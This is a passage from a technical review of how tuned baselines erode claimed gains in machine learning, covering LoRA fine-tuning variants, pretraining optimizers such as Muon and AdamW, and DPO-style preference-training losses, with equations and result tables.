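A real model has many weights, and the curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. That direction limits the learning rate for the whole model, because it is the first in which steps overshoot as the learning rate increases.

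PiSSA's starting values make high curvature likely because both matrices are initialized from the top singular components of W, so a small change to either one alters the output. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so a small change to A initially has no effect on the output.

Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue, for the trainable weights of each layer of Qwen3-0.6B before any fine-tuning. In one layer, it was 4.7 for LoRA and 53.8 for PiSSA. The table compares typical curvatures with the learning rates at which the variants later did best.

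| Variant | Starting curvature, relative to LoRA | Best learning rate, relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times | 10 times lower |
| LoRA-GA | up to 100 times | 18 times lower |

PiSSA fits the simple rule exactly, but the others fit it only roughly. LoRA-GA's best learning rate is much higher than its curvature would suggest. On Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA also started with much higher curvature than LoRA, yet its best learning rate at rank 128 was only about two to three times lower. Some mismatch is expected because the rule describes plain gradient descent, while these experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for every weight, and because the curvature changes once training begins.

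DoRA starts with the same A and B as LoRA, and in the Gemma experiments its best learning rate was either the same as LoRA's or one step higher. This partial check suggests that the starting curvature is a plausible explanation of which variants need lower learning rates. Estimating the curvature for one layer takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. The estimate is useful for choosing where to start the search, but it does not predict the best learning rate closely enough to replace the search.

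### The unified study of January 2026

A month earlier, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had reached much the same conclusion with different models. It reports more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and 19 variants, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model for mathematics and programming, and smaller models for language understanding and image classification. Most experiments used rank 8, and all used a single seed.

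At the lowest learning rate, one millionth, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and LoRA only 52.8%. At their best learning rates the order was reversed:

| Method | GSM8K, best score | HumanEval (programming), best score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 75.51 | 48.17 |
| LoRA+ | 75.59 | 47.64 |
| RandLoRA | 75.59 | 50.30 |
| RaSA | 74.30 | 49.31 |
| LoRA-One | 74.68 | 47.79 |
| DoRA | 74.53 | 47.18 |
| PiSSA | 72.86 | 47.41 |
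| LoRA-GA | 72.02 | 46.65 |

The two studies agree that plain LoRA is a strong baseline, but they disagree about PiSSA and LoRA-GA. Lee and colleagues found that both practically tie with LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B, whereas He and colleagues found that PiSSA trails LoRA on GSM8K by 2.7 points and LoRA-GA trails it by 3.5. Rank probably explains part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used rank 128 for that comparison and found that PiSSA does worse than LoRA at low ranks. When He and colleagues repeated some of their tests at rank 128, LoRA-GA trailed LoRA by only 0.75 points on GSM8K and tied with it on HumanEval.

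They also explain the variants' early advantage differently, attributing it to plain LoRA's small gradients at the start of training. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger, which helps when the learning rate is too low or the training too short, but not once LoRA has a suitable learning rate. This explanation is compatible with the curvature one, since starting values that make the output more sensitive to A and B can increase both the gradients and the curvature.

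The range of learning rates in this study was too narrow for some variants. On GSM8K, six of the 19 (HiRA, RaSA, AdaLoRA, DenseLoRA, DeLoRA and MoSLoRA) scored highest at 0.001, the highest rate tested, so their best scores may be higher than reported. LoRA had already peaked at 0.0005. In the image tests, where He and colleagues tested rates up to 0.005, HiRA and DeLoRA came within 0.15 points of LoRA. The claim that LoRA beats most of its variants therefore depends partly on the highest rate tested, and it is safer to claim only that LoRA keeps up with most of them.

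A few variants did beat LoRA. RandLoRA, which combines many fixed random matrices and trains only their scaling, scored 2.1 points higher on HumanEval but took almost three times as long to train. RaSA, which shares part of its adapter between layers, had the best average over nine language-understanding tasks, with 81.4 against LoRA's 79.7. But these averages use one learning rate for all nine tasks. At 0.0005, RaSA's best rate, LoRA's training failed completely on one task, although LoRA reached its highest scores on three others. When each method uses its best learning rate for each task, the same published tables give averages of 81.9 for LoRA and 81.7 for RaSA. RaSA's lead therefore comes from handling different tasks better at a single learning rate.

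Other shared settings can distort a comparison just as much as a shared learning rate. He and colleagues found that adding dropout lowered LoRA-GA's score on GSM8K from 72.0% to 51.3%, but hardly affected most other methods. LoRA-GA calculates its starting values from the model's behavior without dropout, so they no longer fit once dropout changes the inputs. He and colleagues turned dropout off for every method in the main tests. If they had left it on, as the DoRA and MiLoRA papers did, they would have found LoRA-GA to be a very poor method.

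### Differences that remain after tuning

Some small differences between the methods depend on the rank. In Lee's math tests on Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, but 0.33 points better at rank 256. MiLoRA showed the opposite tendency. DoRA's largest gain over LoRA was 1.1 points, at rank 8. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each setting had only three seeds, but a paper that tests a single rank could make any of these variants look good.

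Many of the variants are supposed to learn faster, an advantage that could disappear by the end of a long training run. Lee and colleagues tested for this by varying the number of training examples from 5,000 to 395,000. The tuned methods improved at nearly the same pace, and their scores generally stayed within a standard deviation of one another, so the main tests probably didn't miss a large gain in speed.

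Lee and colleagues used a common recipe that largely followed PiSSA's original one. DoRA and MiLoRA had originally used a different learning-rate schedule, some dropout and, in several experiments, adapters on fewer layers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tuning these settings as well might produce further gains. They tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

LoRA-One is the best evidence that a gain can survive tuning. It resembles LoRA-GA but selects and scales the parts of the gradient differently. Its paper is one of only two in the audit that tuned both the learning rate and the batch size for plain LoRA, and Lee and colleagues note that it still reported an improvement of about 2% on a Llama model. They did not test LoRA-One, but in tests by He and colleagues it scored slightly below LoRA on both mathematics and programming. Those tests don't refute the original result,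 because they used a different Llama model, a single seed and one fixed value for LoRA-One's scaling setting.

A variant may be worth using for reasons other than its best accuracy. PiSSA tolerates too high a learning rate better than most. On Llama-2-7B at 0.0011, it still scored about 27% on both mathematics and programming, while each of the other four methods fell to nearly zero on at least one of them. This could matter to someone who can do only one training run. DoRA, however, took twice as long to train as LoRA in He's measurements and used 75% more memory, although a standard memory-saving technique removed most of the memory difference. The MiLoRA paper reported that models fine-tuned with its method forget less of what they knew before, but neither retest measured this.

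## Optimizers for language-model pretraining against a tuned AdamW

Tuning every method separately, as the LoRA retests did, takes far more compute in pretraining, where a language model learns from scratch to predict billions of tokens of text. Researchers who propose a new optimizer have therefore often reused old settings for AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models and the usual baseline. Many of them claim that their optimizer needs half as much text as AdamW to reach the same loss.

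### AdamW, Muon and the measure of speedup

At every training step t, each weight w has a gradient g, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

It then changes the weight:

w_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)w_t − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. AdamW makes this correction by dividing m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t. Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.95 and the first gradient is 2. Both averages are then 0.2, and the correction turns them into 2 and 4. Since 2/√4 = 1, the gradient moves the weight by η. A first gradient of 0.002 would move it by the same amount, so a weight with small gradients can change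 as much as one with large gradients.

The factor 1 − ηλ applies weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. With η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks a weight by 0.08% per step. Ranganath (2026) explains in *Navigating LLM Valley* that the older Adam optimizer applied the decay through the gradient, so the division by √v̂ distorted it. AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It also averages past gradients, giving a matrix M. Muon keeps the components that a singular value decomposition (the technique behind PiSSA) would find in M, but gives them all roughly the same strength. An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon divides M by its overall size to get X and then repeats one formula five times. Akhtar, Nounou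 and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give it as

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

This changes a component of strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. If M has two components with strengths 10 and 1, both end up at about 0.7. Directions that are weak in the gradients therefore get about as large an update as the dominant one. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the rest, such as the word embeddings. SOAP, Shampoo and Kron also use the matrix structure, in different ways, and researchers call the group matrix-based optimizers.

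The usual measure of speedup is a ratio of tokens. If AdamW needs 26 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 20 billion, the speedup is 26/20 = 1.3 times, or 30%. This ratio doesn't account for how long each step takes. It is also very sensitive to small differences in loss, so a slightly mistuned AdamW can make the other optimizer look much faster. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss may fall only as the 0.05th power of compute, in which case a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% more compute.

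### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in October 2026) tests the claimed speedups over AdamW, most of which are between 1.4 and 2 times. It compares AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The shortest runs use about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal, and the longest normally use eight times as many.

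One study started with a recipe that several optimizer papers had taken from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for models of about 100 million weights. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the speedups claimed for new optimizers. In one of the study's own AdamW searches, the best learning rate was 0.008, more than 13 times the rate in the GPT-3 recipe.

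Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have made the comparison unfair, as it did for LoRA variants with different best learning rates. Lion, which uses only the sign of each update, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately by coordinate descent. Starting from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They stopped when no single change met this threshold. In one AdamW search, a longer warmup (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263.

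They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and training length. For six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between combinations. Even that required too much compute at 1.2 billion weights, so they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results.

To calculate speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size:

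L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. They looked up how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss and divided that number by the tokens the other optimizer had used.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers did best, at about 1.3 times AdamW's speed for models of up to 520 million parameters, but at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times. NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in a small change to the averaged gradient, had about the same speedup at that size. Muon and NAdamW reached a lower loss than AdamW, but this did not improve their benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks with AdamW, 66.98% with Muon and 66.70% with NAdamW.

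The published speedup for SOAP (1.4 times) was the closest to the measured one, and its paper was one of the few that had tuned AdamW separately. The paper on Sophia had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, yet claimed a speedup of 2 times. Wen and colleagues found that the Sophia paper's code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. The baseline was therefore weak even though it had been tuned. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion weights.

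The result also depends on when researchers compare the optimizers. Most pretraining runs gradually lower the learning rate toward the end, and much of the improvement in loss comes during this decay. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times in this phase, so the one that leads halfway through may be behind by the end. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

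### Why another careful benchmark ranked them differently

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also tuned every optimizer, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. In their main comparison, on models with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS did best, clearly ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS corrects each gradient to reduce its random noise. The result for MARS and Muon directly conflicts with that of Wen and colleagues, who found Muon faster than MARS and did not test AdEMAMix.

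Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient, which should favor optimizers that average out the noise. The difference in batch size probably reflects the hardware. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight H100 processors for these experiments, whereas Wen and colleagues had 128 smaller chips, which need large batches to run efficiently.

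The noise argument fits AdEMAMix better than it fits MARS. In tests by Semenov and colleagues on models with 124 million weights, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but ranked second with batches of 262,000, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument.

Semenov and colleagues trained their 720-million-weight models with batches of a million tokens, so batch size can't explain that ranking. Wen and colleagues suggest that tuning does. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best in their own searches at 520 million weights. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate for the embeddings separately from its rate for the matrices, which improved its results.

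The version of Muon also matters. Semenov and colleagues tested the original and a later version that applies weight decay to all the weights. The later version did much better at every size they tried, so testing only the original would have understated the method's performance. Each team also had some stake in its ranking. Pagliardini, Semenov's coauthor, is the lead author of the AdEMAMix paper, and Wen and colleagues were defending their own results when they explained the disagreement. They call their explanation an initial investigation, and it is plausible but only partly tested.

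### Whether the advantage fades in larger models

If Muon's speedup really falls from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, it may disappear in the much larger models that companies train. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results to a model with 7 billion weights and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW after Chinchilla-optimal training.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the decline came from the hyperparameters. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million weights and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. The learning-rate rule, μP, aims to keep changes in each layer's output about the same size as the network gets wider. The decay rule makes the weights' shrinkage per step inversely proportional to the width. With both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up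 to 1.4 billion weights. When the team left the learning rate and decay unchanged in the larger models, the advantage quickly vanished. Even with a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion weights.

This may explain the decline in the earlier benchmark. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion weights with a full search, but only for AdamW. For Muon, they adjusted the learning rate to the model's size and treated the best weight decay as stable. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on the larger models and found no improvement. But they tested only about 20 tokens per weight and ignored the extra computation in each optimizer step.

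Kaiyue Wen, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang, who had worked on the benchmark, also helped develop a remedy called Hyperball. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that it builds on a side effect of normalization. Doubling all the weights in a matrix often leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so the output depends mainly on the matrix's direction when its entries are treated as one long vector. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to a matrix of length 10 turns it by about 0.01 radians, but the same update turns a matrix of length 20 only half as far. By controlling the matrix's length, weight decay indirectly controls how fast its direction changes.

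Hyperball controls that speed directly. It takes the update u from any optimizer, fixes its length relative to the matrix and then restores the matrix to its original length R:

W_(t+1) = R · N(W_t − ηR · N(u_t))

N divides a matrix by its length. With a learning rate of 0.01, every update is 1% as long as the matrix, whatever the model's size. When Wen and colleagues varied the network's depth and width, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 without it.

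At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% faster. The Hyperball version's advantage grew as training lengthened from one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal length. This is good evidence that a gain can last, because one of the two comparisons reused the carefully tuned setup from the earlier benchmark.

Other results in the Hyperball paper are weaker. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball made almost no difference to Muon. After 3,325 steps, the loss was 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 without it. The benchmark also shows how easily an uneven comparison can suggest a large speedup. AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.2790, which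 would make ordinary Muon 1.7 times as fast, but the AdamW entry was a single run and the Muon entry was tuned.

Two later studies also found lasting gains. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports speedups over AdamW of 1.4 to 1.7 times for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times for SOAP, roughly constant across most training lengths. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of 8 to 72 billion weights and found both optimizers consistently better than AdamW. The difference was clearest with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. These experiments don't directly test the prediction for 7 billion weights, because the training was longer. They also did not tune every optimizer separately. Khona and colleagues set the learning rates so that the average update size matched across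 optimizers, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon as models get wider.

### Scaled weight decay and the share that survives

By 2026 many researchers had adopted Muon, and new papers began to use Muon itself as the baseline. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proposed a small change to its weight decay. Ordinary decay multiplies the weights by 1 − η_tλ at each step, where η_t is the current learning rate. Scaled decay multiplies them by

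1 − η_tλ · (η_t / η_max)

where η_max is the peak learning rate. When the learning rate has dropped to half its peak, scaled decay is half as strong as ordinary decay, and it continues to weaken toward the end of the run. In Apte's largest test, a model with 932 million weights reached the best loss of ordinary Muon in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. That is about 30% fewer steps, or a speedup of 1.42 times. Both runs used identical hyperparameters.

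But Xin (2026) calculated in *Tune the Baseline First* that, with the same λ and a typical schedule, scaled decay applies only 73% as much decay as ordinary decay over the whole run. If the shared λ is too high for both methods, performance suffers more with ordinary decay. Some of the reported gain could then come from weaker decay, which lowering λ would also achieve.

To test this, Xin tuned both methods in November 2026. Learning rate and weight decay act largely through their product, ηλ, and the good combinations lie along a narrow diagonal when the two are plotted against each other. Xin therefore varied the learning rate and the product together. The diagonal also suggests a possible weakness in coordinate descent, which changes one hyperparameter at a time and can get stuck when improvement requires changing both.

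The first model had 1.9 million active weights (the ones it uses for any one token). With shared settings from a Microsoft recipe, scaled decay beat ordinary decay by 0.0350 bits per byte, a measure of loss, for a 1.52-fold compute saving. Both methods worked better with much less decay. The best product was about 0.19 times the shared value for ordinary decay and 0.26 times for scaled decay. With both tuned, the gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte (95% confidence interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), a 1.03-fold saving, though scaled decay was still better with all four seeds.

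This makes it possible to express the surviving gain as a ratio:

surviving share = gap with both methods tuned / gap with shared settings

For the smallest model, the share is 0.0026/0.0350, or about 7%. For the two larger models, Xin varied only the product and kept the learning rate fixed. The table uses this simpler search for all three sizes, which raises the smallest model's share to 10%.

| Active weights | Gap with shared settings | Gap after tuning | Surviving share |
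|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The share doubles for two reasons. The tuned gap grows by 43%, which suggests that scaled decay may help larger models more, and the gap with shared settings shrinks because those settings suit the larger models better. If the gap with shared settings had stayed at 0.0350, the share would have risen only to about 15%. Because the surviving share depends on how poorly the original settings suited the baseline, the tuned gap is a better measure of what the method contributes.

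The evidence for growth is thin because it comes from three model sizes, and only the smallest has more than one seed. The fitted best product lay outside the tested range for scaled decay on the middle model and for both methods on the largest, so a wider sweep could change the gaps at those two sizes. Xin had planned a model with 51 million active weights but lacked the compute to run it.

The results also don't show how much of Apte's 30% would remain if ordinary decay were tuned. Xin's shared settings came from Microsoft's recipe, and Apte's settings may have suited ordinary Muon better or worse than those did. Judging by its training length, Apte's smallest model had about 30 million active weights, twice as many as Xin's largest. Apte also trained on about 600 tokens per active weight, five times as many as Xin. To settle the question, someone would have to tune ordinary decay on models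 of Apte's size, whereas all 81 of Xin's runs fitted on one small graphics processor.

### Equal data, equal time or equal tuning

All these speedups are measured in data or training steps, but Muon's extra matrix calculations also take time. Akhtar and colleagues measured how much this matters. In October 2026 they compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and a small image classifier, which they trained once on balanced classes and once on very imbalanced ones. For each task, they tried 23 settings per optimizer, chose the best using one seed, and then trained with it on five other seeds, starting both optimizers from the same weights.

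The table shows which optimizer had the lower validation loss, averaged over the course of training.

| Task | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 17.7 million weights | Muon by 3.3% | AdamW by 7.0% |
| Language model, 33.6 million weights | Muon by 4.5% | AdamW by 3.4% |
| Images, equally common classes | Muon by 17.0% | Muon by 19.7% |
| Images, unequal classes | Muon by 22.4% | Muon by 22.3% |

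With equal data, Muon also had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But it processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed, because its optimizer step took more than half of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. On the language models, the slowdown more than cancelled Muon's advantage.

The time comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Muon. When the AdamW language run finished, the Muon run was less than halfway through and its learning rate was still high. A Muon run planned to end then would have completed its learning-rate decay and probably reached a lower loss. The slowdown also depends on the code and the model's size. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the overhead of matrix-based optimizers below 10% per step in larger models.

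Akhtar and colleagues also measured the effect of less tuning. With one randomly chosen candidate, Muon's result was on average 13.7% worse than its own best, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With five candidates, the gaps fell to 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW. A small tuning budget therefore hurts Muon more, although these figures don't show which optimizer would do better with that budget.

Dahl and colleagues proposed an older benchmark, AlgoPerf, in 2023. They argued that researchers should submit training algorithms to a common competition instead of choosing their own baselines. AlgoPerf scores an algorithm by how quickly it reaches a set level of accuracy on several tasks, such as translation and speech recognition, using the same hardware for every entry. In one division, entrants supply a range of hyperparameters, and the organizers try five settings from it on each task. In the other,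 any tuning counts as training time.

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams. A version of Shampoo won the first division and trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate decay, won the second and was about 8% faster than the baseline. No other entry in that division beat the baseline. Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, which helps explain why few optimizer papers include a test of this kind.

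A second round, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, reported in October 2026, required each entry to use one configuration for all nine tasks, apart from the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, and the better of two Muon entries came sixth. In a separate analysis, the organizers tried 100 configurations of several optimizers and estimated how fast each would reach the targets relative to a time budget:

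| Optimizer | One configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

Muon is clearly faster when tuned separately for each task, but slightly slower with a single configuration. The two Muon entries scored 0.28 and 0.42. When the organizers changed one thing at a time, they found that hyperparameters accounted for most of the difference, and faster code contributed much less.

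An entry submitted as AdEMAMix came second. Its settings phased in the slower gradient average over 500,000 steps, but none of the tasks ran for much more than 113,000, so the average had almost no effect. The entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slower average came twelfth out of 13.

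## Preference-training methods for aligning language models

The optimizer comparisons concerned pretraining, which produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions the way people want. Developers usually correct this in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In preference training, it then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Since 2023 researchers have proposed dozens of preference-training methods, and many of their papers report gains over direct preference optimization (DPO), which *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes as the most widely adopted method. When one team tuned eight of these methods on the same models, most of the advantages over DPO disappeared.

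### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It learns these scores from the preference pairs. The probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l is taken to be

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), then lets the language model write answers and adjusts its weights to raise their scores. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from.

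DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. For any reward function, a formula describes the model that best balances reward against the penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability a model gives to answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

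r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the preference probability and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

At the start of training the model equals the reference, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely. The bracket rises to log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22, but with β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

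Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO appeared in May 2023, but that people needed until about the fall to find data and settings that made it work.

### How the variants depart from DPO

IPO scores an answer as DPO does, by its log ratio to the reference model, but its loss pushes the gap between the two answers' scores toward a fixed target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the loss penalizes gaps above the target as well as below it. SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which is meant to remove length bias. Its loss also includes a target margin γ by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's.

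ORPO scores an answer by its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. It also adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, so a pretrained model can be aligned in a single stage. ASFT uses the same odds and added loss, but raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately, without comparing them.

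In the table, s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is the weight of the preference part.

| Method | Score of an answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log ratio to the reference | −log σ(β(s_w − s_l)) |
| IPO | Log ratio to the reference | (s_w − s_l − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | −log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − γ) |
| ORPO | Log odds | SFT loss − λ log σ(s_w − s_l) |
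| ASFT | Log odds | SFT loss − λ[log σ(s_w) + log σ(−s_l)] |

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) made the largest well-known claim, reporting gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 technical questions.

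With the open model Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues measured AlpacaEval 2 scores of 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO and 11.8% for IPO. Two of the variants, ORPO and IPO, did worse than DPO when a competitor ran them. A year later, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *SimPER* that a loss with no hyperparameters beat earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. They also showed that SimPO's results depend heavily on its hyperparameter γ.

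### PPO against DPO

Researchers had earlier disputed whether DPO could replace PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better on all of them. They found that PPO's performance depends on normalizing the advantages (how much better an answer scored than expected), using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. They also argued that DPO can learn to favor answers unlike any in its training pairs.

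PPO was the older method here, so this is another case of a baseline that improved once someone had tuned it. But PPO also learns from new answers that the model generates during training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set, so the comparison changes the training data as well as the loss. Comparing DPO with its variants avoids this problem because they can all learn from the same pairs.

### Eight losses with tuned settings

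Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in an ICML paper, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested the five losses above and three others that use DPO's score (APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO). Every method started from the same SFT model, trained on about 208,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Each method then trained that model on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

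For each method they tried at least six values of β, generally testing each with four learning rates. The ranges differed between methods because a good value for one loss can be useless for another. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

The table gives win rates in percent for two Llama models. "Pairwise" losses depend on the difference between the two scores, and "pointwise" losses treat each score separately.

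| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.02 | 1.4 | 10.27 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 6.8 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 6.8 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 6.4 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO, converted | Pairwise | 10.67 | 6.6 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 6.0 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
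| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 5.1 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 4.8 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT, converted | Pointwise | 10.63 | 5.1 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all the methods do about as well as DPO or worse, and their table largely supports this. On the 8B model, the best method leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard errors are about 0.8, and by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. The AlpacaEval win rates without length correction fit the conclusion less well, at 28.6% for ORPO and 23.7% for DPO. Longer answers may account for this gap, since most of it disappears with the correction.

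Mathematics tests with Qwen models also support the conclusion, and they don't need a judge model because a program can check the answers. DPO had the highest average score of the eight methods across six problem sets at both model sizes, with 30.2% at 7 billion parameters and 32.8% at 14 billion.

The retest also included Mistral 7B, trained on the same two datasets that Meng and colleagues had used. This allows a rough comparison of SimPO's lead over IPO before and after the additional tuning:

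| | SimPO | IPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues | 21.5 | 11.8 | +9.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 23.1 | 24.5 | −1.5 |
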